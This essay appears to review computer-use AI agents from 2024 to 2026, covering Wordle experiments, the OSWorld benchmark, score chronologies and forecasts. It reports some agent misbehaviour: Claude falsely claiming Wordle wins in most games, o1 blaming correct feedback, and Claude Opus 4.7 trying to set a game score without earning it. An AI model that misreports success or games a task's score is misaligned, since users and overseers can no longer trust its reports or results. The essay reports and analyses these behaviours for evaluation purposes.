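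Once the game began, Claude sometimes misread the colours. It also failed to delete words that the game had rejected, which left it unable to continue. On 29 December it typed WALK, which is too short, and then MASH without clearing the row, so the game showed WALKM and accepted nothing further. Claude then suggested DASH, MATCH and HAPPY, and wrongly reported that it had won with HAPPY.

To find out where the errors came from, the researchers repeated the puzzles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, neither of which controlled the computer. Both models received a more detailed prompt and, after each guess, a picture of just the board.

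| Outcome of 63 puzzles | Claude with computer use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with pictures of the board | o1 with pictures of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 17 | 34 | 50 |
| Wrongly reported a win | 42 | 16 | 5 |
| Ran out of guesses without claiming a win | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Gave up after an invalid word | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Blamed the feedback | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Claude's score doubled when it no longer had to use the mouse and keyboard. But the prompt and the picture were better too, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from that change. o1 misread fewer than 2% of the letters' colours, but this was enough to lose 13 of the 63 puzzles. When the colours it had read contradicted each other, it sometimes responded that the feedback was wrong, but it didn't check the picture again.

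Perez-Cruz and Shin concluded that the agents were poor at recognising and correcting their own mistakes, and that this was the main obstacle to trusting them to work unsupervised. In two-thirds of its games, Claude reported success without having won. False reports like these are worse than admitted failures because someone then has to check everything the agent does. The researchers expected these systems to be useful as assistants to staff before they could replace anyone.

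Their own observations suggest a narrower conclusion, though. Claude noticed errors when the screen made them obvious, such as when a button hadn't responded, but did much worse when it had misread the screen, because it treated its reading as fact. The other games show the same mixture. In a quiz about faces, Claude handled the buttons well but once missed that the same photograph was still on the screen and typed a second name after the first. In Flashback, where players put historical events on a timeline, it kept placing events too low. In one of its two games it described a placement as a success when it had earned only a single point for being close, and in the other it recognized that it was losing points but still couldn't fix the problem.

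The comparison with humans is also weak. Perez-Cruz and Shin describe the games as easy for people but didn't measure how often people win them. OpenAI's Operator played only two games, on a different site because the *New York Times* was suing OpenAI. It gave up on one after 17 minutes and four words.

The optimists replied that training could target this fault. If reward depends on a check of the final board, a false claim of victory earns none, so reinforcement learning should make such claims less common. The results offer some support, because o1, which was trained to reason step by step, did far better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same prompt and pictures. Perez-Cruz and Shin considered the argument that self-correction would appear once models became intelligent enough, and rejected it as circular. They thought developers would have to train it explicitly, which is close to the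 optimists' proposal.

### Avoiding the interface

By 2026, agents could complete many tasks that had defeated the models above, and sceptics had changed their argument. In July of that year, Steelman Labs accepted that agents often got results but claimed, using examples from OSWorld 2.0, that they "mostly avoid the interface". To book a hotel suite, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found the address where the site sends bookings and sent one there directly. It combined two images in GIMP by writing a Python script. In a task that involved playing a game, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to set the score to 150 without earning it.

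The first two examples would please most users, but the last is plainly cheating. Steelman Labs objects to the shortcuts because some work can only be done through a GUI, and because bypassing it can have side effects the software's designers didn't plan for. It also thinks reverse-engineering a website is a wasteful way to replace a few clicks.

According to the company, agents do this because they can't use interfaces at a human level. They look at one screenshot at a time, so they miss what happens between screenshots and react too slowly. The company cites WebGames, a benchmark of simple tasks that need the reaction time and hand control of an ordinary website user. People succeed more than 95% of the time and models are "far behind", although the essay gives no figure for models. The company predicts that larger models won't close this gap.

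Steelman Labs is developing an agent with a separate, faster component for controlling the mouse, so it benefits if readers decide that everyone else's design will fail. It offers a demonstration video of its own model but no benchmark score. Douglas had taken the opposite view in the interview with Patel. He knew robotics companies often pair a large model for planning with a small one for movement, but he expected a single model to do both eventually, using only as much computation as each task needs.

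The essay's evidence can also be explained in other ways. An agent may submit a booking directly, without using the interface, because it is bad at clicking or because it is good at programming and this is quicker. The essay doesn't compare the two methods on the same task, so it can't show which explanation is right. It also reports that agents on OSWorld 2.0 spend most of their actions viewing and operating the screen, which is odd if they mostly avoid the interface. Perhaps they try the GUI, struggle, and then look for a way around it.

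The company's other figure, a best result of 26.2% on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, is even weaker evidence of how well agents use graphical interfaces. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that agents averaged 2.6% on the hardest tier and that their trouble was with long, many-step jobs. An agent could answer a single finance question correctly and then fail when it had to use the answer in the rest of the job.

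## Benchmark scores from 2024 to 2026

Optimists and sceptics both quoted scores from OSWorld, whose tasks have stayed largely the same since April 2024. The best reported score rose from about 12% that spring to about 90% in the summer of 2026. But the scores in between aren't all directly comparable, because the benchmark's creators revised it and developers tested their agents under different conditions.

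### How OSWorld works

Nine computer science students, who also co-wrote the original paper, built OSWorld's 369 tasks over more than three months. Xie and colleagues put the total effort at about 1,800 hours. They found many of the tasks on forums, in tutorials and in how-to videos, and adapted 84 from earlier benchmarks. Tasks that combine several programs were hard to find, so they invented many of those. Of the final tasks, 268 use one program and 101 use more than one. The programs include the Chrome browser, LibreOffice, GIMP, the email program Thunderbird, the video player VLC and the code editor VS Code.

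Each task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. The agent can't damage the real computer, and the testers can return the virtual one to a saved state after every attempt. Before the agent starts, a setup script downloads files, opens programs and arranges windows, so the agent often begins partway through some work, which is usually when people ask for help.

When the agent stops, a second script checks the result. It retrieves the relevant data from the machine, such as a saved spreadsheet or the browser's cookies, and compares it with what the task requires. If the user wanted to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, the script checks whether any remain in Chrome's cookie data. The tasks differ so much that the students had to write 134 evaluation functions. Some of these give partial credit, so an agent's total may not be a whole number of tasks.

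Each script has to recognise every correct result. For each task, two authors who hadn't written it tried it out, and the team spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks. They later found that they had still missed many errors.

The best agent in the original paper, GPT-4 with the accessibility tree and no screenshots, passed 12.24% of the tasks. The best agent that used screenshots alone, Google's Gemini Pro Vision, passed 5.80%. That score is the fairer starting point for a forecast about agents that use a GUI by looking at it. GPT-4 passed about 27% of the tasks in VS Code and GIMP but less than 4% of those in LibreOffice, whereas the human participants scored between 70% and 75% in every category.

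### The July 2025 revision

XLANG Lab, the research group that maintains OSWorld, released a corrected version called OSWorld-Verified 15 months later. According to the lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people worked for two months on more than 300 problems, many of them reported by companies that used the benchmark, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance.

Some of the problems came from changes to live websites. Shopping and travel sites had begun to block automated visitors, and a site that measures internet speed had removed the export button that one task required. Other tasks depended on timing. In one, the agent had to paste a picture at the cursor, which the setup script positioned by pressing the down key eight times. If the word processor hadn't finished loading, the cursor ended up in the wrong place before the agent started.

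The checks also rejected some correct work. The double-spacing task that Abhyankar and colleagues timed has an empty line between its two paragraphs. An agent could reasonably change that line's spacing or leave it alone, but the script accepted only one of these. In another case, the creators had labelled a request to change the background of VS Code as impossible, then found that an agent could do it by installing an extension.

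XLANG Lab mostly changed the checking scripts rather than the tasks, to keep new scores roughly comparable with old ones. It also moved the tests to Amazon's cloud, where 50 virtual machines can run at once. Until then, developers had tested agents on their own machines, where a slow computer could lower an agent's score. Some had modified the tasks to get better results.

Not every model scored higher on the revised tasks, although more lenient checks should raise scores. Claude 3.7 rose from 28% at launch to 35.6% in XLANG Lab's test on the revised tasks, both with a limit of 100 steps. The model behind OpenAI's Operator fell from 32.6% in a test that Simular reported to 31.3% in XLANG Lab's, both with 50 steps. The scaffolds may have differed as well as the tasks, so an original score can't be reliably converted into a Verified one. XLANG Lab kept the human score of about 72% from the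 original study, although agents were now tested on corrected tasks.

The name OSWorld-Verified is slightly misleading because "verified" describes the tasks, not the scores. A developer can run its own agent on the benchmark and publish the score. To appear on the official list of verified results, it must give XLANG Lab the agent's code so that the lab can run the test, although institutions the lab trusts can submit recordings of their own runs instead. Xie and colleagues, who maintain the website, also let developers leave out eight Google Drive tasks that often fail to load, which is why many scores are out of 361 tasks.

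### The best scores in order

In the table below, "checked" means either that the result is on XLANG Lab's verified list, which Yutori reproduces as of 7 August 2026, or that the benchmark's creators ran the test for the original paper. Most of the self-reported scores are from Steel.dev's OSWorld leaderboard, which was last updated on 11 October 2026. A dash means the listing doesn't give the number of attempts.

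| Date | System | Score | Benchmark | Result | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 with accessibility tree | 12.24% | Original | Checked | One |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0% | Original | Self-reported | — |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator model | 32.6% | Original | Reported by Simular | — |
| March 2025 | Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 | 34.5% | Original | Self-reported | — |
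| July 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% | Verified | Checked | One |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | Verified | Checked | One |
| October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 69.9% | Verified | Checked | Best of 10 |
| October 2025 | AGI, Inc.'s OSAgent | 76.26% | Verified | Self-reported | — |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.6% | Verified | Checked | Best of 10 |
| December 2025 | UiPath Screen Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.1% | Verified | Checked | One |
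| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | Verified | Self-reported | — |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% | Verified | Checked | One |
| May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.6% | Verified | Checked | One |
| July 2026 | Intelligence Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Verified | Checked | One |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Verified | Checked | One |
| By October 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 86.1% | Verified | Self-reported | — |

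At the 2024 deadline, agents were far below the human score. LLM Stats lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 22.0% in *OSWorld Extended* and 14.9% in *OSWorld Screenshot-only*. Simular, which makes the Agent S scaffolds, later put the top score at the end of 2024 at around 20%.

The largest jump came between March and July 2025, and much of it was due to scaffolds. OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% by itself on the revised tasks but 56.0% inside Agent S2.5. The leader at the time, CoACT-1, was also a scaffold and could both use the mouse and write code. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best model without a scaffold, scored 43.9%, about 17 points lower. A year later the scaffolds' lead had shrunk to about four points, with Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best scaffold at 90.2%. This fits Douglas's expectation that a single model would eventually do the work of several components, although the scaffolds also had less room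 left to improve.

An agent first passed the human score of 72.36% on the verified list on 11 December 2025, less than three weeks before the 2025 deadline. Simular (2025) announced that Agent S had scored 72.6% and called it a breakthrough in operating computers "with human-like reliability". The margin was less than one task out of 361, and the score was a best-of-10 result. With one attempt, the same agent averaged 66.0% over five runs.

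Best-of-10 is a legitimate way to build an agent, since the selector doesn't know which attempts have passed the check. But it is weak evidence of reliability, because it helps only when an agent gets different results on the same task. It is also easier in a virtual machine that testers can copy and reset than on someone's own computer, where an agent can't unsend an email if another attempt turns out better. The better end-of-2025 figure for comparison with a person who tries a task once is the 67.1% that UiPath's agent reached on December 24 without using code or the accessibility tree. This is about five points below the human score.

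Verified scores for single attempts passed the human score in early 2026. Lenovo's HIPPO Agent, which could write code, reached 74.5% in February. In April, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1% and Holo3, from the French start-up H Company, scored 80.4%. Neither had a separate way to run code. Between February and April, OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4, but the verified list in August did not include that score. Digitalic, an Italian technology magazine, compares it with 47.3% for GPT-5.2.

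The top score of 90.2% belongs to a company from Zhejiang in China. 赵 (2026), in *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军*, a report on a Hangzhou news site, calls it the first Chinese team to lead the ranking. Its agent could run code, and this matters because many of the tasks don't require a GUI. Digitalic cites an estimate by Epoch AI that agents can solve about 15% of the tasks in a terminal and take shortcuts with Python scripts on another 30%. Claude Fable 5's 86.0% is therefore better evidence of skill with a GUI, even though it is lower. (Fable 5 could presumably still open a terminal window and type commands into it, as a person could.)

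The highest new score since August is 86.1%, which Alibaba reported for its own Qwen3.8-Max. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* instead reports computer-use results for the company's newest model on the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0. The best agents score 86% to 90% on the original tasks, which leaves little room to measure further progress, especially as some of the remaining failures may be due to faulty checks.

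### AGI, Inc.'s 76.26%

AGI, Inc.'s *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025) reported in October that the start-up's OSAgent had scored 76.26%, which it called "superhuman". If the claim had stood, agents would have passed the human score by a clear margin with two months left in 2025. The result appeared on the official leaderboard but later disappeared. Yutori's copy of the verified list has no entry for OSAgent, and Steel.dev includes the score only as self-reported. Simular evidently didn't count the result either, since it announced in December that its own agent was the first to pass the human score.

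AGI, Inc.'s account of OSAgent's training gives a good reason for doubt. The company used reinforcement learning on a very large number of "synthetic and OSWorld tasks", with scripts that checked each attempt and provided the reward. If the training tasks included those in the benchmark, OSAgent, unlike the human participants, had practised on the test tasks and received feedback on each attempt. The company may instead have meant new tasks on OSWorld's virtual machines, which would be much less of a problem, but it doesn't specify which.

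If OSAgent was trained on the test, it may well still have completed about 76% of the tasks, but its score would have the same weakness as CC-Net's on MiniWoB++. A smaller irregularity is that AGI, Inc. reports 274.52 points out of 360, although XLANG Lab allows only 361 or 369 tasks. If the nine missing tasks of the full 369 counted as failures, OSAgent's score would still be about 74%.

The company's explanation for its success is plausible. It trained OSAgent to check the result of each action and correct mistakes on the next turn, which is the skill Perez-Cruz and Shin found lacking when Claude played Wordle. The first checked score above 76.26% came in April 2026, when another developer's agent, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78.3%. So AGI, Inc. was at most about six months ahead, but its claim isn't enough to establish whether agents reached human level in 2025.

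### Higher scores from the same models

In 2026, Anthropic changed the scaffold it uses to test its models, fixing a problem with a zoom tool and raising the output limit from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens per turn. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 78.0% to 82.8% after the change, according to gentic.news. The next model, Opus 4.8, scored 83.4%. LLM Stats lists this as a 5.4-point gain over the older Opus 4.7 score, but warns that part of the gain comes from the scaffold. Compared with the newer score, the gain from the model itself is only 0.6 points.

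Whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the human score of 72.36% depended on the test, although the model was the same each time. At launch, Digital Applied reported Anthropic's figure of 72.5%, just above the human score. The checked result from March 2026 was 72.1%, just below it. Anthropic later restated its score as 78.5%, clearly above the human score. Vellum's *Claude Sonnet 5 Benchmarks Explained* credits the company with disclosing the change openly.

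The higher figures may be fair. If a faulty tool stopped a model from reading small text, the earlier score understated what the model could do, and users benefit from the repair too. But anyone who fits a trend to Anthropic's scores from the spring and summer of 2026 will mistake some of the repair's effect for progress in the models. The increases are also larger than the gaps between many neighbouring systems on the leaderboard.

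### What the 2024 scores predicted

A forecaster at the end of 2024 could have extrapolated from that year's scores. Suppose the best score was 12.24% in April and 22.0% in December. A straight line through these points rises 1.22 percentage points a month. Another twelve months would add about 15 points, for a score of about 37% in December 2025.

A straight line eventually passes 100%, so many forecasters prefer a logistic curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off near the top. On this curve it is the odds of success that grow at a constant rate. If *p* is the share of tasks an agent passes, then the odds are:

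*p* / (1 − *p*)

The odds roughly doubled in eight months, from 0.139 in April 2024 to 0.282 in December. If they kept growing at this rate for another twelve months, they would reach 0.811, which is equivalent to a 45% share of tasks (0.811 / 1.811).

Both answers were much too low. The best checked score in December 2025 was 67.1% with one attempt and 72.6% with ten. But the predictions also change a great deal with small changes to the inputs:

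| First score, April 2024 | Second score | Straight line, December 2025 | Logistic curve, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.24% | 22.0%, dated December 2024 | 37% | 45% |
| 12.24% | 24.5%, dated December 2024 | 43% | 54% |
| 12.24% | 22.0%, dated October 2024 | 45% | 59% |
| 5.80%, screenshots only | 14.9%, screenshots only, dated October 2024 | 36% | 67% |

If the best score at the end of 2024 had been 24.5% instead of 22.0%, the logistic prediction would have been nine points higher. Dating the 22.0% score to October, when Anthropic released computer use, raises the prediction by more than that, because the same improvement then took six months instead of eight.

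In the last row, both scores come from agents that saw only screenshots. The logistic curve through them gives 67%, almost exactly what UiPath's agent scored without code or the accessibility tree. Comparing agents that receive the same kind of input makes sense, and would have given a forecaster a better reason to expect fast progress. But the match is probably luck, because the straight line through the same two scores gives 36%.

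Both curves pass exactly through the two scores, so it would take at least a third score to show that one fits badly. The 2024 scores also gave no indication of what would drive progress in 2025. Scaffolds that more than doubled a model's score, agents that mixed code with clicks, and selection from ten attempts all raised the top result, and XLANG Lab changed the checks in the middle of the year. An extrapolation in December 2024 could reasonably have supported a forecast that agents would complete between a third and two thirds of the tasks, but that range is too wide to predict whether they would come close to the human score.

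### Other benchmarks

The human score on OSWorld is low compared with some other benchmarks. Xie and colleagues also gave people 100 tasks from WebArena, an older benchmark of 812 tasks on websites, under the same conditions. People completed 88% of them correctly and took a median of 35 seconds, less than a third of the time they needed for an OSWorld task. The students in Koh and colleagues' test of *VisualWebArena* did about as well. An agent that passed 75% of the tasks on each benchmark would beat people on OSWorld but fall well short of them on both web benchmarks. Agents may also find the web tasks easier, so we can't infer much about one benchmark from a human-level result on another.

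Agents matched people on the tiny web tasks of MiniWoB++ in 2022 and on OSWorld's short desktop tasks around the start of 2026. They did less well against people on broader tests published later that year. One of these, OS-Omni, tests agents on long tasks across Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that in November 2026 agents were still significantly behind people at completing long tasks and coping with different platforms. Good results on OSWorld's Linux desktop therefore don't guarantee good results on a phone.

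*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), another newer test, assesses how agents reach the final state. It divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models, calibrated against human judgements, to decide which subgoals an agent has achieved. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. One would normally expect a higher score on OSWorld-Pro, since an agent that fails a task can still achieve some of its subgoals. The agent may sometimes have reached the right result without taking the expected steps, or the judges may have missed some of the steps it took. Dong also found that agents still misclicked and took actions unrelated to the current subgoal, two and a half years after Xie and colleagues found badly aimed clicks in most failed runs.

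## How the forecasts compared with what happened

Forecasts published before the deadlines are a fairer test of whether people saw the progress coming than curves chosen afterward, because anyone who knows the later scores can find a curve that would have predicted them. Some of these forecasts were about computer tasks in general and turned out far too optimistic. Others were about the OSWorld score and came much closer, though the largest of them was too pessimistic.

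### The blindfold test

The January 2024 market on Manifold had 111 traders. To settle it, the creator planned to put on a blindfold on January 1, 2025, and direct an AI agent, by voice alone, to resolve the market as YES. If this took more than 30 minutes, the market would resolve as NO.

The creator added more rules over time. The agent could be free or paid, open-source or proprietary, but it had to open a web browser and log in to Manifold by itself. Other users could also settle the question by demonstrating an agent that resolved a Manifold market under the same restrictions. The creator could keep giving spoken directions while the agent worked, which made the test easier, although the blindfold would prevent the creator from seeing misplaced clicks.

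At the start of January 2025, the creator of one market tried to resolve it using Anthropic's computer-use demo. The demo hit a rate limit (a cap on usage in a given period) and crashed because it couldn't recover automatically. It also had no voice interface. The creator gave traders two days to suggest an agent that did, and added a rule that the agent must not need custom code. One trader had found two promising programs. The creator couldn't get one to work and excluded the other under the new rule, while admitting that this reading of the criteria was "frankly ad-hoc". The creator reasoned that a demo built in four or five hours just to win this market wouldn't prove anything.

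The market resolved as NO on 4 January. The creator disliked the outcome because the main bottleneck had turned out to be the voice interface, and offered refunds to traders who had understood the question differently. The creator thought someone could probably have added a voice interface to Claude's demo and improved it until it could click through this one market. A trader who had bet on YES for roughly that reason accepted the resolution because nobody had done it by the deadline.

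The same creator ran a more informative test of the demo for a smaller Manifold market with 17 traders, giving Claude five tries at each of seven tasks and requiring at least four successes.

| Task | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exit the text editor Vim | Passed | Claude did this very easily |
| List the open browser tabs | Passed | Also very easy, with only five tabs because the demo's screen was tiny |
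| Send an email | Passed | Claude kept putting the title in the recipient field, but usually corrected this after an error message |
| Find a market and download its banner image | Failed | Rate limits |
| Resolve a Manifold question | Failed | Rate limits, before Claude could log in |
| Transfer money between bank accounts | Failed | Claude refused |
| Drag a file to another folder | Failed | Claude apparently couldn't drag |

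Only the last failure clearly concerns skill with a GUI. The rate limits were a restriction on the service, so they aren't evidence about Claude's ability. Claude may have refused out of caution about money rather than because it couldn't find the right buttons. The passes aren't very impressive, though. Exiting Vim takes a couple of keystrokes and no mouse, and the creator had already opened the inbox for the email task. A person who typed the title into the recipient field would probably not repeat the mistake after the first error.

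NO was correct, but the market is poor evidence for it. OSWorld is much better evidence, because the best agents at the end of 2024 still scored far below humans, and a good voice interface built in December would not have changed that gap. A YES would also have been weak evidence. One trader thought it was already possible to write an agent that could resolve a Manifold market, though not one that could handle any website, and bet on NO only because logging in looked difficult. If that trader had been wrong about the login, the market might have resolved as YES while agents still failed three quarters of OSWorld's tasks.

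### What 421 forecasters expected

AI Digest's survey avoids most of these problems because it asked for a number that somebody else would measure. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and asked respondents to forecast the best OSWorld score by the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The organisers told respondents that the students had scored 72.4% and the best agent so far 24.5%. That agent ran on GPT-4o and, like the agents in *VisualWebArena*, received screenshots with marks on the elements it could use.

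After the organisers filtered the responses, 421 people remained, and 352 of them answered the OSWorld question. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, so they were not typical of the public. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four fifths of these had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI says the respondents were probably more bullish about near-term progress "than almost anyone else in the world".

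The respondents' median forecast for OSWorld was 60%, higher than the projections from both the straight line and the logistic curve through the 24.5% score. The typical respondent therefore expected progress to speed up, but not enough for agents to reach the human score. The final result was 72.6%, so the median forecaster expected about three quarters of the actual improvement from 24.5%.

Among respondents who explained their forecasts, those with high numbers tended to see the remaining failures as engineering problems that more researcher time and effort would solve. Douglas similarly thought that computer use had mainly suffered from neglect. Respondents with low forecasts thought that OSWorld required skill with images, which language models tended to lack. Epoch AI thinks this argument was overstated, because an agent can do much of OSWorld without a GUI, though probably few people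 knew that at the time. If so, the pessimists may have been partly right about GUIs but wrong about the benchmark, since some of the improvement came from agents that could write code.

The respondents were also fairly good at judging their own uncertainty. Of the 127 who gave a valid range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the answer, 85.8% gave one that did, so their ranges were, if anything, a little too wide. It's unclear whether Epoch AI calculated this figure before or after the organisers revised the result.

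Across the survey's five benchmarks, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third overall, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on pretty much every benchmark except one in mathematics. The median respondent also overestimated progress in coding, forecasting 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, when the result was 80.9%. Douglas's claim that coding was the easier skill to train might suggest the opposite, but the best coding agents had already passed half of the tasks when the survey opened, so they had less room to improve.

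### Which score counted

The organisers first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. The change doubled the median forecaster's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points, but it did not reflect any improvement in the agents.

The higher figure is Agent S3's best-of-10 score, and it's unclear whether it should count. A Manifold market on the same question, with 34 traders, gives the survey's rules in detail. An agent could use any scaffold as long as it had no systematic unfair advantage over the students. The rules excluded pass@k, in which an agent makes several attempts and the benchmark's checking script picks a successful one, because each student had one attempt and couldn't see the script.

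One trader argued that best-of-10 is different because its selector has no access to the script either. The organisers evidently agreed, although the students had only one attempt each.

Another rule, which was harder to satisfy, limited spending on an agent's computing to the wages of a human doing the same task. At $20 an hour, the 112 seconds that the median task took the students cost about 62 cents, which leaves roughly six cents for each of ten attempts. An attempt can involve up to 100 steps, each with a call to a large model, so Agent S3 probably exceeded this limit. The rule was difficult to enforce because developers often didn't publish their costs. A trader raised this problem with CoACT-1 in August but assumed that it qualified.

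The benchmark had also changed since people made their forecasts. When XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified in July 2025, Eli Lifland, who was in charge of resolving the survey's questions, told a trader that he would try to estimate the score on the original tasks. If he couldn't get an estimate from OSWorld's creators, he would use his best guess or cancel the question. But the organisers ended up using a Verified score. Epoch AI reports that a further 10% of the task instructions changed after the July revision. If these changes fixed errors that had made tasks too hard, scores would rise without any improvement in the agents, though it isn't known how much of the 12.6 points this explains.

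The traders were also confused about the result. Near the end, one asked whether any system had passed 70%, not realising that the leaderboard's default view left out scaffolds such as Agent S3. The market resolved to the 70–80% range on 17 January 2026. If the organisers had accepted only single attempts, it would have resolved to 60–70%.

### Later and smaller forecasts

The same question appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site that combines its users' probability estimates. An early copy of the page shows ten forecasters and a median of 70.8%. By mid-June 2025, there were eleven forecasters and the median was 72.3%, with an interquartile range of 62.9% to 82.3%. After a twelfth person joined, presumably later that year, the estimate was 71.9%.

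These medians were much closer to 72.6% than the survey's 60% was. The June figure is impressive because agents were still far from that score. Six weeks later, the best score in the first batch of verified results that Yutori lists was 53.1%. But the medians came from only a dozen people, who could update their answers as the year went on, whereas the survey closed in January.

The closing date mattered because OpenAI released Operator three days later, with a score well above 24.5%. Forecasters who answered after that could take the new score into account. Manifold also ran a version of its market in a currency that traders could exchange for cash, and closed it early, on 12 February 2025. At that point, the bets of its nine traders implied a 58% chance of a score of at least 70%. This forecast was much higher than that of the survey's respondents, who had not seen Operator's result.

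The June median on Metaculus was also almost identical to the human score, so forecasters there gave agents about an even chance of matching the students by the end of 2025. That seems about right in hindsight, since agents passed the human score with ten attempts but not with one.

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. In a footnote, they forecast that agents would score 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025, compared with 38% for Operator and about 70% for a skilled non-expert. They forecast 80% for the end of the year, but only for a model that a leading company was still using internally. They expected the public to get access to a model this good around April 2026.

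In the scenario, agents with these scores are still less useful than people. The copy that Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum heads its mid-2025 section "Stumbling Agents" and describes agents that impress in selected examples but are unreliable in practice. It compares even the stronger model of early 2026 to a "scatterbrained employee" who needs careful management and does badly at simple tasks that take a long time.

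Agents missed the 65% target, with the best verified score at the end of August being CoACT-1's 60.8%. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a blog post from that October, nevertheless called the scenario's predictions accurate but late "by weeks, not months". It cited scores of about 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September and 70% for Agent S3 a few days later.

Commenters were less impressed. One pointed out that the forecast covered only about four months, so a delay of a month or more was a large share of that period, and doubted that even a hardcore sceptic of the scenario would have missed by much more in such a short time. Others argued about the benchmark, because the forecast was for the original OSWorld and not the revised version. One suggested that the best agents might have scored only about 56% on the original tasks, but withdrew the claim that progress was obviously slower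 after the post's author pointed out that the revision hadn't raised every model's score.

The 70% score was also a best-of-10 result. With one attempt, the same agent averaged 62.6% over ten runs, and no single-attempt score on the verified list passed 65% until 11 December. If mid-2025 ended on 31 August, agents were forecast to reach 65% within 150 days of publication. They took 184 days with ten attempts and 252 days with one, so progress ran at about 82% and 60% of the forecast speed, respectively.

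In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their whole scenario in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that progress on their quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, which matches the number in their OSWorld forecast only by coincidence. The measures included revenue, coding scores and the computing power used for training. The mean was 75% when they averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, but they trusted this figure less because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. They judged that most of their qualitative predictions were on pace, including the prediction that computer-use agents would struggle to find many users.

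The 80% forecast is harder to grade, because outsiders don't know what companies were using internally in December 2025. No public agent had a verified score that high by then. The forecast for public models was almost exactly right on timing. The first verified score above 80% was Holo3's 80.4%, on 20 April 2026. But Holo3 is a specialised model from a start-up, and the forecast was made with a general model from the leading company in mind. The first model from a large laboratory to pass 80% on the verified list without an outside scaffold was Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, in July. Counting Anthropic's self-reported scores would make that date somewhat earlier, depending on which of its scaffolds one accepts.

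### "All computer tasks"

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made the most ambitious forecast for the end of 2025. He predicted on Twitter that by then AI models would beat any human on any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in 10 minutes. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who later came 14th in AI Digest's survey, turned this into a Manifold question, *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*. He planned to ask people for counterexamples in January 2026 and judge them himself. By default, every Manifold user counted as a typical white-collar worker, except for skills that at most a tenth of users would have.

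The question had 88 traders, who gave it a 25% chance early in 2025. That looks too high for a question that a single good counterexample could settle. One trader made this argument and estimated 15%. The trader noted that the models of 2024 completed about half of a set of tasks that take people 4 to 15 minutes, but that this was average performance and the question was about the worst case. Another trader was more hopeful because the question's exception for unusual skills removed many of the hardest tasks.

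Results on OSWorld suggest that counterexamples were still easy to find at the deadline. The best single-attempt agent failed 32.9% of the tasks, while the students had failed 27.6%. Even if the agent failed every task that the students failed, it must have failed another 19 of the 361 tasks, about 5%, which a student completed. Some of these failures may be due to faulty checks or the changes to the benchmark, but the question was worded so that one real case would make Ngo's prediction wrong, and it almost certainly was.

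A trader had already noticed that the question's original title seemed to require only one task on which AI beat people, which would have almost guaranteed a YES. Wildeford changed the title to match Ngo's claim. He also ruled that scheduling a meeting by email counted as a computer task, but pretending to be in the office on a video call with the boss did not.

### How much the wording mattered

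The forecasts of OSWorld scores can be compared directly, and the verdict on each depends on whether best-of-10 results count:

| Forecast | When made | If ten attempts count | If only one counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey median: 60% at the end of 2025 | November 2024 to January 2025 | 12.6 points too low | 7.1 points too low |
| Metaculus median: 72.3% at the end of 2025 | June 2025 | 0.3 points too low | 5.2 points too high |
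| *AI 2027*: 65% in mid-2025 | April 2025 | About one month late | More than three months late |
| *AI 2027*: 80% at the end of 2025, inside a company | April 2025 | Best public score 7.4 points lower | Best public score 12.9 points lower |

On either count, the survey's forecast was too low and *AI 2027*'s forecast for mid-2025 was too early. The direction of the error depends on the count only for Metaculus. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the survey's respondents as "about right on benchmarks", which is fair for the five benchmarks together but slightly too favorable for OSWorld.

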